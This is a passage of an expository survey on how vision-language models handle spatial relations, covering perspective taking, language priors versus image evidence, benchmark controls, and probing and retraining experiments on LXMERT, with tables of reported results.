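If d is the step from the man to the bag, the bag is on his right when d · r is positive and on his left when it is negative. The bag is to the viewer's left, so d = (−1, 0). When the man faces the camera, f = (0, −1) and r = (−1, 0), so d · r = 1 and the bag is on his right. When he faces away from the camera, f = (0, 1), the product is −1, and the bag is on his left. When he faces the viewer's right, f = (1, 0), the product is 0, and the bag is directly behind him.

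Two bounding boxes give a rough estimate of d but no information about f, so a model that uses only the boxes cannot answer in the man's frame, however precise the coordinates. It has to get the direction he faces from the image. It also has to know which frame the speaker means. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *AlloEgo-VLM* that people often leave the frame unstated, while models default to the observer's view.

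Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the angle between the model's viewpoint and a pictured person's in *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*. The models saw the person in a room from above, with a letter or number on the floor, and had to decide whether the symbol was on the person's left or right. An arrow marked the direction of the person's gaze, because in pilot tests the models had trouble reading it from the figure. Guessing would score 50%.

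| Angle between the viewer's and the person's perspective | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–45° | 78% | 61% |
| 45–90° | 59% | 56% |
| 90–135° | 44% | 50% |
| 135–180° | 19% | 66% |

GPT-4o's 19% is far below chance, which means it kept answering from the viewer's perspective when the person's was nearly opposite. The reasoning model o3 did best when the two views were nearly opposite and worst at intermediate angles. This fits a shortcut of swapping left and right when a figure faces the viewer, which works at 180° but fails at 90°, as in the example of the bag directly behind the man. Both models are now several generations old, and another OpenAI reasoning model, o4-mini, did better than either on parts of this test.

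Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency in a larger survey, *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*. They showed 103 models strings of characters and asked how each would look to someone on the opposite side. Most models scored below chance, and about three-quarters of the errors repeated the camera's view. When each skill was tested separately, models did well at reasoning about another person's beliefs and better than chance at mental rotation, but they failed when a question required both.

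### Two maps, one conversation

Speakers who share a viewpoint can still have different information. In the HCRC MapTask, a collection of 128 recorded conversations, one person (the giver) describes a route and another (the follower) draws it. Neither sees the other's map, and the maps differ on purpose. A landmark may be missing from one map, or appear twice on the giver's and once on the follower's.

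In *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue*, Li, Gatt and Poesio (2025) used GPT-5 to record which landmark each participant had in mind for 13,077 references. The participants meant the same landmark in 72.1% of cases. In 26.0% the listener had not yet settled on one, and in 1.8% the two had different landmarks in mind without realising it. Landmarks that appeared twice made up only 7.3% of references but nearly half of these misunderstandings.

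In one conversation, the giver meant the lower of two meadows, but the follower had only the upper one. The follower asked "a vast meadow?" and the giver confirmed it. The mismatch became clear only when the follower described the meadow as just below the blacksmith's and the carpenter's. Position words repaired the misunderstanding, so a listener who skips over them will miss it.

Li, Gatt and Poesio (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Sharing*, then tested whether models can detect such mismatches. A model read a dialogue from its start through the current stretch of the route, with one expression marked, and answered yes or no to whether both people meant the same landmark by it. The main model was Qwen3-VL-8B. The table reports macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) for the "yes" and "no" classes, so the rarer class counts equally.

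| Information besides the dialogue | Macro-F1 | Correct when they match | Correct when they don't | Share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.591 | 59.0% | 67.7% | 51.5% |
| Both maps | 0.671 | 82.2% | 51.8% | 72.7% |
| Giver's map only | 0.669 | 87.9% | 43.6% | 79.1% |
| Written list of map differences | 0.668 | 81.0% | 52.8% | 71.6% |
| Blank images | 0.407 | 22.0% | 91.0% | 18.4% |
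| Maps with another pair's landmarks | 0.402 | 22.2% | 88.4% | 19.3% |

The maps raised the overall score mainly by making the model answer "yes" more often. Plain accuracy rose from 61.4% without maps to 73.7% with both, but a program that always answered "yes" would score 72.1%. The average of the two "correct" columns, which cancels out much of a general lean towards one answer, rose only from 63.4% to 67.0%. The model also became more confident when it was wrong about references that didn't match.

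Li and colleagues conclude that the model took a landmark's presence on the maps as evidence that the two speakers had agreed on it. The written list of differences had nearly the same effect as the pictures, so the cause was the content of the maps, not the use of images. The blank and mismatched maps are weaker controls, because a map that doesn't show the landmark under discussion gives the model a reason to answer "no". Those results show that not every image produces the effect, but they don't isolate the effect of an image without content.

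The effect also varied between models. With both maps, the share of "yes" answers rose from 48.3% to 70.7% for Qwen3-VL-2B and from 27.9% to 40.0% for Gemma-3-4B, but fell from 36.8% to 22.5% for Qwen3-VL-4B. All five models tested had at most 12 billion parameters, and the result may not carry over to larger ones.

### Asking for what is missing

The models in the MapTask study could only listen in on a conversation, whereas a participant who isn't sure which meadow the other person means can ask. In *When Seeing Is Not Enough*, Wang and Rambow (2026) tested eight models as the Matcher, which has to find the item that a partner, the Director, has in mind. The items were abstract tangram figures and photographs of dogs and baskets, with 12 to 18 candidates at a time. GPT-5.4 played the Director, working from descriptions that people had produced in successful games. The test therefore covers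 visual detail and questioning, but not spatial relations.

What the Matcher knew at the start varied across four conditions:

- *Static*: a full description, with no questions allowed.
- *Full*: the same description, with questions allowed.
- *Partial*: only the least informative detail from the description, with questions allowed.
- *None*: no description, and only "yes", "no" or "unclear" in reply to questions, much as in GuessWhat?!.

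| Matcher | Static | Full | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 87.5% | 89.9% | 89.0% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 69.5% | 71.4% | 59.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.1% | 69.4% | 65.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 67.8% | 65.3% | 54.5% | 37.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 56.0% | 60.0% | 58.4% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.8% | 50.5% | 44.0% | 23.9% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 47.9% | 49.0% | 37.1% | 13.5% |
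| Qwen3-VL-8B | 33.6% | 35.0% | 35.3% | 21.6% |

Seven of the eight models scored higher when they could ask questions about a full description, though only GPT-5.4's gain was statistically significant. Two of the best models, Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.5, did at least as well when they started from one uninformative detail and could ask questions as they did with the full description and no questions.

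Every model scored lowest when it had to build up the description from nothing, even though it asked the most questions there. Five well-chosen yes/no questions are enough in principle to single out one of 18 candidates, since 2⁵ = 32. But yes/no replies also carry less information than the free answers in the Partial condition, so the drop reflects both poor questions and less informative replies, and the experiment cannot separate the two. Gemini-3.1-Pro asked more questions than GPT-5.5 and still scored lower in this condition.

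The models were also overconfident, most of all when they started with little information. They could revise earlier choices as the dialogue went on, but did so in under 2% of matches. Of the 49 revisions, 26 corrected a mistake, 18 replaced one wrong answer with another, and 5 changed a right answer to a wrong one.

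## Where language priors come from and how strongly they steer spatial answers

A model that lacks the information needed to answer a question still produces an answer, which has to come from its expectations. Those expectations also influence the answer when the model does have the information. For example, a model trained to predict likely text starts out rating "on the table" as a much more likely place for a cup than "under the table". If the image shifts those odds only a little, the model still answers "on the table", even when the cup is under it.

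### Prior plus evidence

For two competing answers, Bayes' rule expresses this in one line. Let q be the question and v the visual information:

log [P(on | q, v) / P(under | q, v)] = log [P(on | q) / P(under | q)] + log [P(v | on, q) / P(v | under, q)]

The left side is the log-odds of "on" given the image. The first term on the right is the prior. The second is the evidence, which compares how likely this visual information would be if the cup were on the table versus under it.

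Suppose the cup is under the table, half hidden by a chair leg. In this invented example, the model's starting odds are 50 to 1 for "on", so the prior is ln 50 = 3.91. The image evidence is ten times likelier if the cup is under the table, which adds −ln 10 = −2.30. The sum is 1.61, or odds of 5 to 1, so the model gives "on" a probability of 83% and answers wrongly even though the image evidence favored "under". With starting odds of only 2 to 1, the sum would be 0.69 − 2.30 = −1.61, and the same evidence would have given "under" a probability of 83%.

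This calculation is rational. If cups are on tables 50 times out of 51, an observer who can barely make out the scene does best to say "on". But a clear photograph of a cup under a table should favor "under" by far more than 10 to 1. A wrong answer can therefore mean that the model got too little from the picture or that its prior is stronger than real-world frequencies justify, and the answer alone doesn't show which.

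A vision-language model doesn't compute the two terms separately, but its output has the same form. The last layer gives each possible next word a score, called a logit, and the difference between two logits is the log-odds between the two words. For yes/no questions, Min, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Why Far Looks Up*, compute the probability of "yes" as

p = σ(ℓ_Yes − ℓ_No)

where σ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability. Reading the same difference with a blank image gives an estimate of the prior, and the change when the real image goes in is the image's contribution. The estimate is rough, since a blank image is itself an unusual input.

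### Three sources of the starting odds

If one answer is more common than the others in the training data, a model can learn to favour it whatever the question. One small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, favours "left" in this way. In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared its answers on CV-Bench, a set of two-option questions about photographs, with the answers it gave when shown a blank grey image instead. On left-right questions, 93.2% of its wrong answers matched the blank-image answer, compared with 62.5% of its correct answers. For the larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the figures were 65.8% and 49.9%.

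Across the three main models, 64.3% of all errors matched the blank-image answer. That figure alone doesn't establish a prior, because with two options many answers will match by luck. Errors need to be compared with correct answers. For up-down questions, and for a third model, InternVL3-2B, errors matched no more often than correct answers did. Cui and colleagues don't trace where the "left" habit comes from. Uneven training answers are a plausible but unestablished cause.

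**Typical arrangements in text.** These odds depend on which objects the question names. In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a man and a chair, where a model may have learned that the man is most likely on the chair. Text also affects the visual evidence, through the captions used to train image encoders. In *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) found little reliable material on spatial relations in LAION-2B, a huge set of captioned web images used for pretraining. Chandhok and colleagues put the share of spatial examples in LAION-2B at 0.2%, against about 35% in the data used to fine-tune LLaVA-1.5. An encoder trained on captions with so few spatial examples gets little practice in telling "on" from "under", so its evidence may be weak where the text odds are strong.

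Some priors come from how objects are typically arranged in images. On flat ground, things farther from the camera appear higher in the picture, up to the horizon. Min and colleagues sorted the depth questions in two benchmarks by whether this rule gives the right answer. It did for 80.9% of them in EmbSpatial-Bench and 60.5% in CV-Bench-3D, and it gave the wrong answer for about 11% in each. The rest were too close to classify. A model must see which object is higher to apply this prior, so tests that blank out or remove the image cannot detect it.

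### What a blind score can show

The most direct way to measure text priors is to test the language model alone. Chandhok and colleagues compared LLaVA-1.5 with Vicuna, the text-only model it builds on, using synthetic pictures in which one object lies left of, right of, above or below another. LLaVA-1.5 got 63.0% right and Vicuna got 25.6%, while guessing would get 25.0%. They concluded that the language prior's contribution was "relatively insignificant".

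That is a fair conclusion about how much priors *helped*. The pictures were chosen to have uniformly distributed placements so that text would give no advantage. On a balanced four-way test, any fixed answer, such as always "above", scores 25%, the same as guessing. Vicuna's score therefore confirms that text gives no advantage, but we cannot tell from it how many of LLaVA-1.5's errors, which made up 37% of its answers, came from falling back on a favourite word. Vicuna is also the language model before LLaVA's training on images, and that training may have added answer habits of its own.

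Blind tests on less balanced material give quite different results. *From Indoor to Open World* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OpenBench, a set of 8,736 questions about videos filmed at walking pace in parks, plazas, campuses and shopping malls, with distances measured by laser scanner and stereo cameras. Compared with answering without it, seeing the video raised the average score by 2.2 to 6.3 points for five of the six model families, including GPT, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, by 12.4 points for Gemini, and by 22.6 points for people. On questions about which of four objects lay closest to another, the video raised people's accuracy by 60.7 points and lowered GPT's by 3.3.

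Wu and colleagues take the small gains from video as a sign that models rely on textual priors. The gains may also be small because the models can extract little from the video, since scores were low even with it (37.2 for the best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, and 29.7 for GPT-5). Under both readings, the video has little influence on the answers. Under the first, the answers follow a consistent expectation, while under the second they are closer to guesses.

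More generally, a blind score above chance shows that a test can be partly answered without the images, but it doesn't show whether a model uses the images when it has them. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 four-option questions right without the images and 55 with them. These scores fit a model that repeats its blind answers and only occasionally uses the picture, but they fit equally well a model that works out every answer from the picture and gets 45 wrong. To tell which is true, researchers have to compare the model's answers question by question, or change the picture and see whether the answer changes.

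The same problem affects tests that supply a box or a point. Visual Genome, a large set of annotated photographs, contains questions that people wrote about a marked region. In *Point and Ask*, Mani, Yoo and colleagues (2020) drew 100 of these questions at random and found that only 17 needed the region to be answered correctly. A model that ignored the box would have been at no disadvantage on the other 83, so a good score on those would be almost no evidence that it could use one.

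Mani and colleagues therefore built questions that need the position. They looked for photographs with two objects of the same kind but, for example, different colours, and asked "What color is this shirt?" with a point on one of them. A model given only the question got 27.8%. With the whole picture but no point, it got 37.4%, and with the point 75.0%. They also took 1,855 human questions that used words to pick out the object, such as "the car on the left", and made a second version with a point in place of the words. The model got 66.5% with the point. With the words instead, it got 26.5%, hardly better than the 22.2% of a model that saw no picture. These models are from 2020, but the design still works. If the score stays high when the position is removed, the questions were too easy to test whether a model uses it.

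Spatial benchmarks still include questions that can be answered from prior knowledge alone. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) list this among the defects of existing tests in *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Understand Spatial Relations?*, and they wrote 5,392 new questions partly to avoid it.

### Pictures that contradict the usual answer

A stronger test uses images that contradict the expectation. The clearest recent measurement comes from *CounterCount* (2026), which pairs an ordinary picture with a copy altered only in how many times some feature appears, so that the number is unusual. *CounterCount* reports that 16 models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people remained nearly perfect. Most of the errors gave the usual number, as a prior would predict, and poor perception alone would not explain that pattern. *Seeing What Is Actually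 There* (2026) also tested edited images, in several domains, and found that errors matching the learned expectation were much more frequent than other errors, especially in counting.

Two of the changes that helped in *CounterCount* correspond to the two terms of the sum. Warning the model that counts might be unusual made it rely more on the image, as expected if the warning weakened the prior. Directing its attention to the parts to be counted also moved its answers towards the image, presumably by strengthening the evidence.

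Min and colleagues provide the closest equivalent for spatial questions. They rendered a tunnel in which objects can sit anywhere on the floor, walls or ceiling, so that height in the picture no longer correlates with distance. By moving two objects around the tunnel wall while keeping their depths fixed, they made pictures with the same right answer, some of which fit the "higher means farther" rule and some of which break it. Wu and colleagues did something similar with size. They made synthetic rooms with normal furniture, made versions with the objects enlarged or shrunk, and asked Gemini-2.5-Pro for sizes and distances.

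| Test | Model | Picture fits the expectation | Picture contradicts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, *CounterCount* | Average of 16 | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Depth in photographs, EmbSpatial-Bench | Qwen3-VL-235B | 73.3% | 41.7% |
| Depth in photographs, CV-Bench-3D | Qwen3-VL-235B | 98.1% | 90.8% |
| Depth in the tunnel, Min and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.776 | 0.360 |
| Furniture size, Wu and colleagues | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 54.7 | 28.3 |

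The tunnel figures are average probabilities given to the right answer, and the furniture figures measure how close the estimate came to the true size, so the rows are not comparable.

The tunnel result allows a rough estimate of how strongly height affects the model's depth answers. If we treat each average as the probability of a right answer on a single question, 0.776 becomes log-odds of 1.24 and 0.360 becomes −0.58. If height adds h when it agrees with the right answer and subtracts h when it doesn't, and everything else the model knows about depth contributes e, then e + h = 1.24 and e − h = −0.58, so e = 0.33 and h = 0.91. On this estimate, height counted for nearly three times as much as all the other depth cues together. The ratio is only indicative, because an average of probabilities isn't a single question, and it is based on a small model from early 2025.

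Cui and colleagues found that, on ordinary photographs, such models use the height rule about as often as it is correct. On the CV-Bench depth questions where the rule clearly favors one answer, Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed it 84.9% of the time, which is also how often the rule was correct. The model does well on average but badly on the exceptions to the rule.

Wu and colleagues also give an example of a size prior persisting despite contrary visual evidence. They photographed a miniature bed, one third of normal scale, and asked Gemini-2.5-Pro how big it was. The model identified a double bed and answered 1.9 metres, and it gave the same answer after they put a real cat in the scene. A bed of that length shrinks to about 63 centimetres at one-third scale, so the cat would have been nearly as long as the bed, a mismatch that people would notice. Results from the synthetic rooms suggest that this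 error wasn't a fluke. When the furniture changed scale, the model's size score fell by almost half, while people's fell only slightly. Its distance estimates also got worse, though by less, and Wu and colleagues suspect that it judged distance from the assumed sizes of familiar objects.

In uncluttered scenes, however, visual evidence now usually outweighs the prior, including in the "under" cases. Kamath and colleagues photographed the same objects in different arrangements, such as a dog under a table and the same dog on top of it. In 2023, all 18 models they tested did poorly, including a version of BLIP that got 56% despite coming close to human level on a standard question-answering benchmark. On one of Kamath's photo sets, Cui and colleagues found that four small recent models answered 85.0% to 99.0% of the left-right questions correctly, and the three they tested on "on" and "under"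 got 92.7% to 98.1%. *Lost in Space?* (2026) also found that newer models do much better on Kamath's benchmark.

Images can also override world knowledge. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) examines cases in which a model contradicts common sense because the picture does. For a bearskin hat in unrealistic colours, one model completed the description with "rainbow" instead of the usual "black", and the image patches that most influenced that answer were those showing the hat's strange colouring. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses 469 recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asks either what colour the object in the picture is or what colour such things usually are. Its analysis keeps only the items on which a model answers both questions correctly, so it shows that models can distinguish the two colours when asked, but not how often they do so unprompted. Colour is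 also easier to read from an image than a spatial relation, so these findings don't carry over directly to left and right.

Reliance on priors also seems to depend on the direction involved. Cui and colleagues describe an earlier blank-image study of 14 models in which every capable model used the image to answer left-right questions, while up-down answers came largely from priors. The exception was "on" and "under" in simple tabletop scenes, where models used the image. This fits the idea that priors fill in where evidence is thin, since photographs have a typical top and bottom but no typical left and right.

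### The same question in other words

If a model answered only from the picture, rephrasing a question without changing its meaning would not change the answer. Khemlani, Tran and colleagues tested this in *Vision language models are unreliable at trivial spatial cognition* (2025) with TableTest, a set of 4,032 computer-generated pictures of two objects side by side on a table. They used eight kinds of prompt on three models: Idefics2, Llama 3.2 and a version of InstructBLIP, which they call BLIP. All three could name the objects at least 96% of the time.

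One prompt named an object and asked whether it was left or right of the other, with the two options in either order. The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over the three models.

| Object in question | "Left" offered first | "Right" offered first |
|---|---|---|
| The left-hand one | 89% | 66% |
| The right-hand one | 70% | 88% |

Accuracy was high when the correct relation came first and about 20 points lower when it came second. Khemlani and colleagues suspected that the models simply repeated the first relation listed, so they added an irrelevant "inside of" to every question. If they were right, accuracy should have fallen most when "inside of" came first, but it was 74% with "inside of" first and 71% with it last. The cause of the order effect is still unknown. Llama 3.2 didn't show it and got 98% of the original questions right.

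BLIP's results come closest to showing a prior acting without opposing evidence. When asked whether statements such as "the blender is to the left of the cupcake" were true, it correctly judged about 73% of the true ones and 23% of the false ones. Assuming that it always answered either true or false, it called about three-quarters of the statements true whether they were or not. When it had to fill the gap in "The A is to the ___ of the B", it was right 92% of the time if the answer was "left" and 12% if the answer was "right", so it nearly always wrote "left". Yet when it had to pick a correct statement from a list of four, it chose one with "left" in only 7% of cases. A language prior in this sense is a set of odds for the next word after a particular string of words, rather than a fixed belief about where things are, so changing the wording can change the odds.

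A model may also fail because it has trouble understanding the prompt rather than because of a prior. As a control, Khemlani and colleagues replaced each picture with two sentences saying which object was on which side of the table. On the hardest prompt, which asked the models to fill in both object names, accuracy was 26% to 39% with pictures and 75% to 96% with text. So the models mostly understood the task and went wrong when they had to get the arrangement from the image. The text nearly contains the answer, though, so the high scores don't show general skill in spatial reasoning.

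Answer format also affects newer systems. *SPATIALAB* (Wasi, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) posed the same 1,400 questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. GPT-5-mini's score fell from 54.29% on the multiple-choice version to 40.93% on the open-ended one, but people's scores fell further, from 87.57% to 64.93%. Questions are harder for anyone without a list of options, so a drop the size of GPT-5-mini's is weak evidence that a model had been exploiting the options.

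Swapping the objects in a question is a sharper test, because a model that judges the relation must change its answer. If the cup is left of the plate, the plate is right of the cup. Cui and colleagues asked their models each of 650 CV-Bench questions again with the two objects exchanged. In 64% to 93% of the models' left-right and up-down errors, the answer stayed the same after the swap. A fixed preference for "left" would produce this result, but so would locating the objects and then failing to work out which one the question was about. A model that looked only at the first object could also repeat its answer. If the cup and the plate were both in the left half of the picture, it would answer "left" both times, because it would be reporting each object's position in the picture instead of the relation between them.

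## Position present in the model but not used: the LXMERT experiments

A model that gives the same answer after a swap may lack information about where the objects are, or it may have that information and not use it. Rösch and Libovický tested both possibilities in LXMERT, where the question is unusually easy to study because every object enters the network with explicit box coordinates.

### What pre-training rewarded

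Because LXMERT averages each object's appearance and box coordinates into one vector, its later layers have to learn to extract position again, and they do so only if it helps with the training tasks. The model was trained to fill in hidden words, answer questions about pictures, decide whether a sentence matches a picture, and predict the class, attributes and features of hidden objects. Rösch and Libovický point out that the targets for hidden objects don't include their position.

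Still, the coordinates were useful in pre-training. Tan and Bansal call them necessary for the hidden-object tasks, in which LXMERT hides about 15% of the objects, or about five per image, by setting their appearance features to zero while keeping their boxes. Without the boxes, all the hidden objects would enter the network as the same vector and get the same guess. The boxes let the network guess, for example, that something just above a shirt is a head. So pre-training rewarded using coordinates to identify objects, but gave little reward for connecting coordinates with words such as "left".

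### Nine questions about every pair of objects

Rösch and Libovický pre-trained four versions of LXMERT. The first got no coordinates, the second got the centre of each object's box, the third got the full box, and the fourth got the full box plus the object's depth, which a separate network estimated from the photograph. They froze each version and trained small classifiers on its object vectors to answer nine yes/no questions about every ordered pair of the 36 objects in an image, or 9 × 36 × 36 = 11,664 answers per image. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

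| Is object A … | No coordinates | Centre | Box | Box and depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| further left than B? | 65.0 | 95.1 | 94.3 | 94.0 |
| lower than B? | 84.1 | 95.6 | 95.2 | 95.0 |
| entirely left of B? | 82.1 | 96.2 | 96.8 | 96.6 |
| entirely below B? | 89.9 | 96.1 | 97.0 | 96.8 |
| inside B's box? | 95.6 | 95.8 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| free of overlap with B? | 72.3 | 74.1 | 75.0 | 74.9 |
| nearer than B? | 77.7 | 83.3 | 83.5 | 88.7 |
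| within the middle of B's depth range? | 75.3 | 75.7 | 75.8 | 76.3 |
| clearly nearer than B? | 78.4 | 84.4 | 84.6 | 89.1 |
| Mean | 80.0 | 88.5 | 88.7 | 89.7 |

With boxes in the input, the classifiers correctly identified which of two objects was further left 94.3% of the time, so the network's output still contained their positions. The centre of each box worked as well as the full box, so a coarse position was enough for these relations.

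Without any coordinates, the mean was still 80.0%. Rösch and Libovický attribute this to layout priors, since the appearance features still reveal what each object is. Besides skies and shoes, their examples include kitchens and offices, which usually span the full width of a picture, so their centres are near the middle.

The separate scores support this explanation better than the mean does. If A is further left than B, then B is not further left than A, so at most 630 of the 1,296 ordered pairs can be a "yes", and a classifier that always said "no" would be right a little over 51% of the time. Against that baseline, 84.1% for up and down is strong and 65.0% for left and right is weak, as one would expect if photographs have a typical top and bottom but no typical left and right. The 95.6% for "inside" probably has little to do with layout, because few boxes lie inside one another and always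 answering "no" would score well there too. Rösch and Libovický don't report such baselines, and the 80.0% mixes the two effects.

### Captions with one word reversed

LXMERT's matching classifier judges whether a caption fits a picture. On ordinary validation data, where half the captions came from other images, it was right 91% of the time. Rösch and Libovický then built a harder set from captions containing a position word with a clear opposite: left/right, above/below, under/over, foreground/background or before/behind. They either replaced the whole caption with one from another image or reversed only the position word. Every item was a mismatch, so they reported recall, the share of mismatches the model rejected.

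| Version | Recall, caption from another image | Recall, one position word reversed |
|---|---|---|
| No coordinates | 97.4% | 1.4% |
| Centre | 96.5% | 0.3% |
| Box | 96.8% | 1.7% |
| Box and depth | 97.1% | 1.2% |

The version with boxes accepted 98.3% of captions with a reversed word, no better than the version that never received a coordinate. Some of those captions were probably not false, because a keyword search also catches phrases like "the right wave", but that can't account for 98%. Even if the model accepted every true caption, its accuracy on an even mix of true and reversed captions would be (100 + 1.7)/2, or about 51%.

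The relation classifiers used the vectors of individual objects, while the matching classifier uses a single summary vector attached to the sentence. This difference may explain the contradiction. Rajabi and Košecká (2023), in *Towards Grounded Visual Spatial Reasoning in Multi-Modal Vision Language Models*, tested what the summary vector contains. They used Visual Spatial Reasoning (VSR), a set of photographs with true and false statements such as "The cat is inside the toilet". With LXMERT frozen and a new classifier trained on the summary vector, accuracy was 60.0%, or 54.0% when tested on objects that were not in the training data. Guessing would get 50%. Retraining the whole network raised these scores to 74.1% and 65.6%, still well below the 95.4% that people reach according to *Grounding Spatial Relations in Text-Only Language Models* (2024). So the frozen LXMERT's object vectors contained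 position, but its summary vector contained little usable information about relations.

Rajabi and Košecká also tested how well coordinates alone can predict spatial relations. They left out relations that depend on depth or on which way something faces, and trained a small classifier to choose among the other nine using the eight coordinates of two boxes drawn by a different model. It chose the caption's relation 42% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Multiplying its scores by how often such pairs of objects appear in each relation raised this to 54%. These figures are probably too low, since a bed that is "next to" a bicycle may also be "left of" it and the test accepts only one answer. They still show that boxes are informative and that a prior can legitimately add to that information.

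### Rare words or easy mismatches?

Rösch and Libovický suggest two reasons why LXMERT never learned to connect the coordinates with position words. One is that these words are rare in the pre-training text. Words for left and right appear in 2.9% of the captions in MS COCO, 3.4% of the captions in Visual Genome and 10.7% of the questions in VQA, a question-answering dataset. Words for up and down appear in 11.2% of the MS COCO captions, but that count includes false matches such as "walking down the sidewalk".

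The other reason is that the mismatches were too easy to spot. In the matching task, half the sentences came from other images, so they nearly always mentioned objects that weren't in the picture. A network can detect such sentences from the objects alone, so "left" or "right" would seldom have decided the answer even if every caption had contained one of those words.

When the answer does depend on position, networks learn to use coordinates. In *What is needed for simple spatial language capabilities in VQA?*, Kuhnle and Copestake (2019) trained several small networks on computer-made pictures of shapes, with statements such as "The lower cross is green". The shapes were placed at random, so there was no typical layout to learn. One network reached about 78% accuracy without coordinates. When Kuhnle and Copestake added a map of coordinates to its image features, it performed roughly as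 well as the better networks, which reached about 97%. But a network called FiLM did equally well without coordinates because its convolutions, which combine neighbouring parts of the image, let it work out relative positions.

### Training on the failure

Rösch and Libovický then changed LXMERT's pre-training in two ways. They turned the nine relation questions into a training task, so the network had to predict where objects lay relative to each other. They also reversed the position word in half of the captions that had one, and trained the matching classifier to reject the altered captions.

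| Version | Mean on nine relations, before → after | Recall on reversed captions, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| No coordinates | 80.0% → 88.2% | 1.4% → 78.1% |
| Centre | 88.5% → 91.6% | 0.3% → 79.5% |
| Box | 88.7% → 92.1% | 1.7% → 79.3% |
| Box and depth | 89.7% → 93.9% | 1.2% → 79.5% |

The experiment combined both changes, so the table doesn't show what each contributed. Position words were as rare as before, yet the model now rejected most of the reversed captions, so rarity alone can't have kept it from learning to do so earlier. The easy mismatches were probably the bigger obstacle.

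It is less clear what the retrained model had learned, since the version with box coordinates scored only about one point higher than the version without them.

The model may have learned to reject captions with position words, whether or not they are true. Because the test contains only false captions, a model that rejected 79% of all captions with such a word would also score 79%. Training wouldn't particularly favor this habit, since it would be wrong on true captions as often as it was right on false ones, but recall can't rule it out. A balanced test, with each true caption alongside its reversed version, could rule it out, because a model with this habit would score (79 + 21)/2 = 50%, while a model that accepted 79% of the true captions and rejected 79% of the false ones would score 79%.

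Parcalabescu, Cafagna and colleagues (2021), in *VALSE*, ran a balanced test of this kind on the original LXMERT. They paired 535 captions with versions in which a language model had replaced a preposition, and had people check that the new versions were false. LXMERT accepted 73.1% of the true captions and rejected 28.4% of the false ones, for an accuracy of 50.8%. It scored the true caption higher than the false one in 60.2% of pairs, so it was slightly sensitive to the change.

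That sensitivity may not come from the picture, however. GPT-1, a text-only model from 2018, chose the true caption in 77.2% of the same pairs by picking the likelier sentence. People rarely write that a man stands under a chair, so a model can reject that caption without the photograph. Parcalabescu and colleagues had tried to avoid this problem by having a language model propose plausible replacements. Rösch and Libovický used a fixed list of opposites, so their reversed captions may well be easier to spot from the words alone.

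The region features may also contain position information. After retraining, the version without coordinates answered "further left than" correctly for 88.1% of pairs. Typical layouts can hardly explain that result, since most scenes are about as common as their mirror images. The object detector probably includes some location information in the features it computes for each region. If so, the version without coordinates still received some position information, and its 78.1% score doesn't prove that it ignored the picture.

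A better test would pair each left/right caption with both the photograph and its mirror image, so that the caption is true of one and false of the other. Because the words are the same in both cases, a model could not score above 50% by rejecting captions just because they contain position words or sound unlikely.

### No gain on ordinary questions

Rösch and Libovický also checked whether the retraining helped on GQA, a large set of questions about photographs. On the 12,578 test questions, LXMERT with boxes scored 59.0% before retraining and 58.7% after. The difference is about 38 questions, less than one would expect from chance. The score rose from 66.2% to 67.6% on questions with left/right words and fell from 49.4% to 48.3% on questions with depth words.

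Coordinates had made little difference to begin with. The original version without coordinates scored 58.1% overall and 65.7% on the left/right questions. Adding the centres raised the left/right score to 69.6%, but adding full boxes raised it only to 66.2%. The centre can be calculated from the box, so the gap between those two scores is probably training noise, and it is nearly as large as the gain from the centres. The GQA results are therefore weak evidence that LXMERT used position at all.

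Rösch and Libovický blame the lack of improvement on the small number of captions with position words and on the detector, which often misses the object in question. They also say they may have weighted the relation task too heavily. Another explanation is that the GQA training questions had already taught the model what it could learn. Left/right words appear in 28.4% of these questions, compared with about 3% of the pre-training captions, and all versions of the model trained on these questions before the test. As an Oracle trained on GuessWhat?! games, LXMERT answered 83.4% of absolute questions correctly, which also suggests that it can learn to use position when a task requires it.

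### Presence and use in newer models

The probes and the reversed captions together show why a successful probe is weak evidence about behaviour. A probe is trained to find the information, while the model's own output layers are trained to do something else. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that, in sentence models, probes recovered properties such as tense about equally well whether or not the model's task required them. A failed probe is also weak evidence that the information is absent, because a probe that reads an average over many image patches can miss information in the separate patches (*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?*, 2026).

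Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher (2026), in *Sophon*, found the same gap in patch-based models. Instead of objects or scenes, they showed the models two overlaid sets of coloured dots that differed by a shift, a rotation or a change of scale. A typical question was which way the red dots should move to line up with the blue ones. Four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered 47% to 52% of questions correctly, about chance, although probes at the position where the answer begins distinguished left from right 80% to 86% of the time. The models nearly always ranked the correct word among their top candidates, but chose between "left" and "right" more or less at random.

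Stronger models did much better. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, none of them their developers' latest models, scored 77% to 83%. People scored 84% to 94% on all but one type of question.

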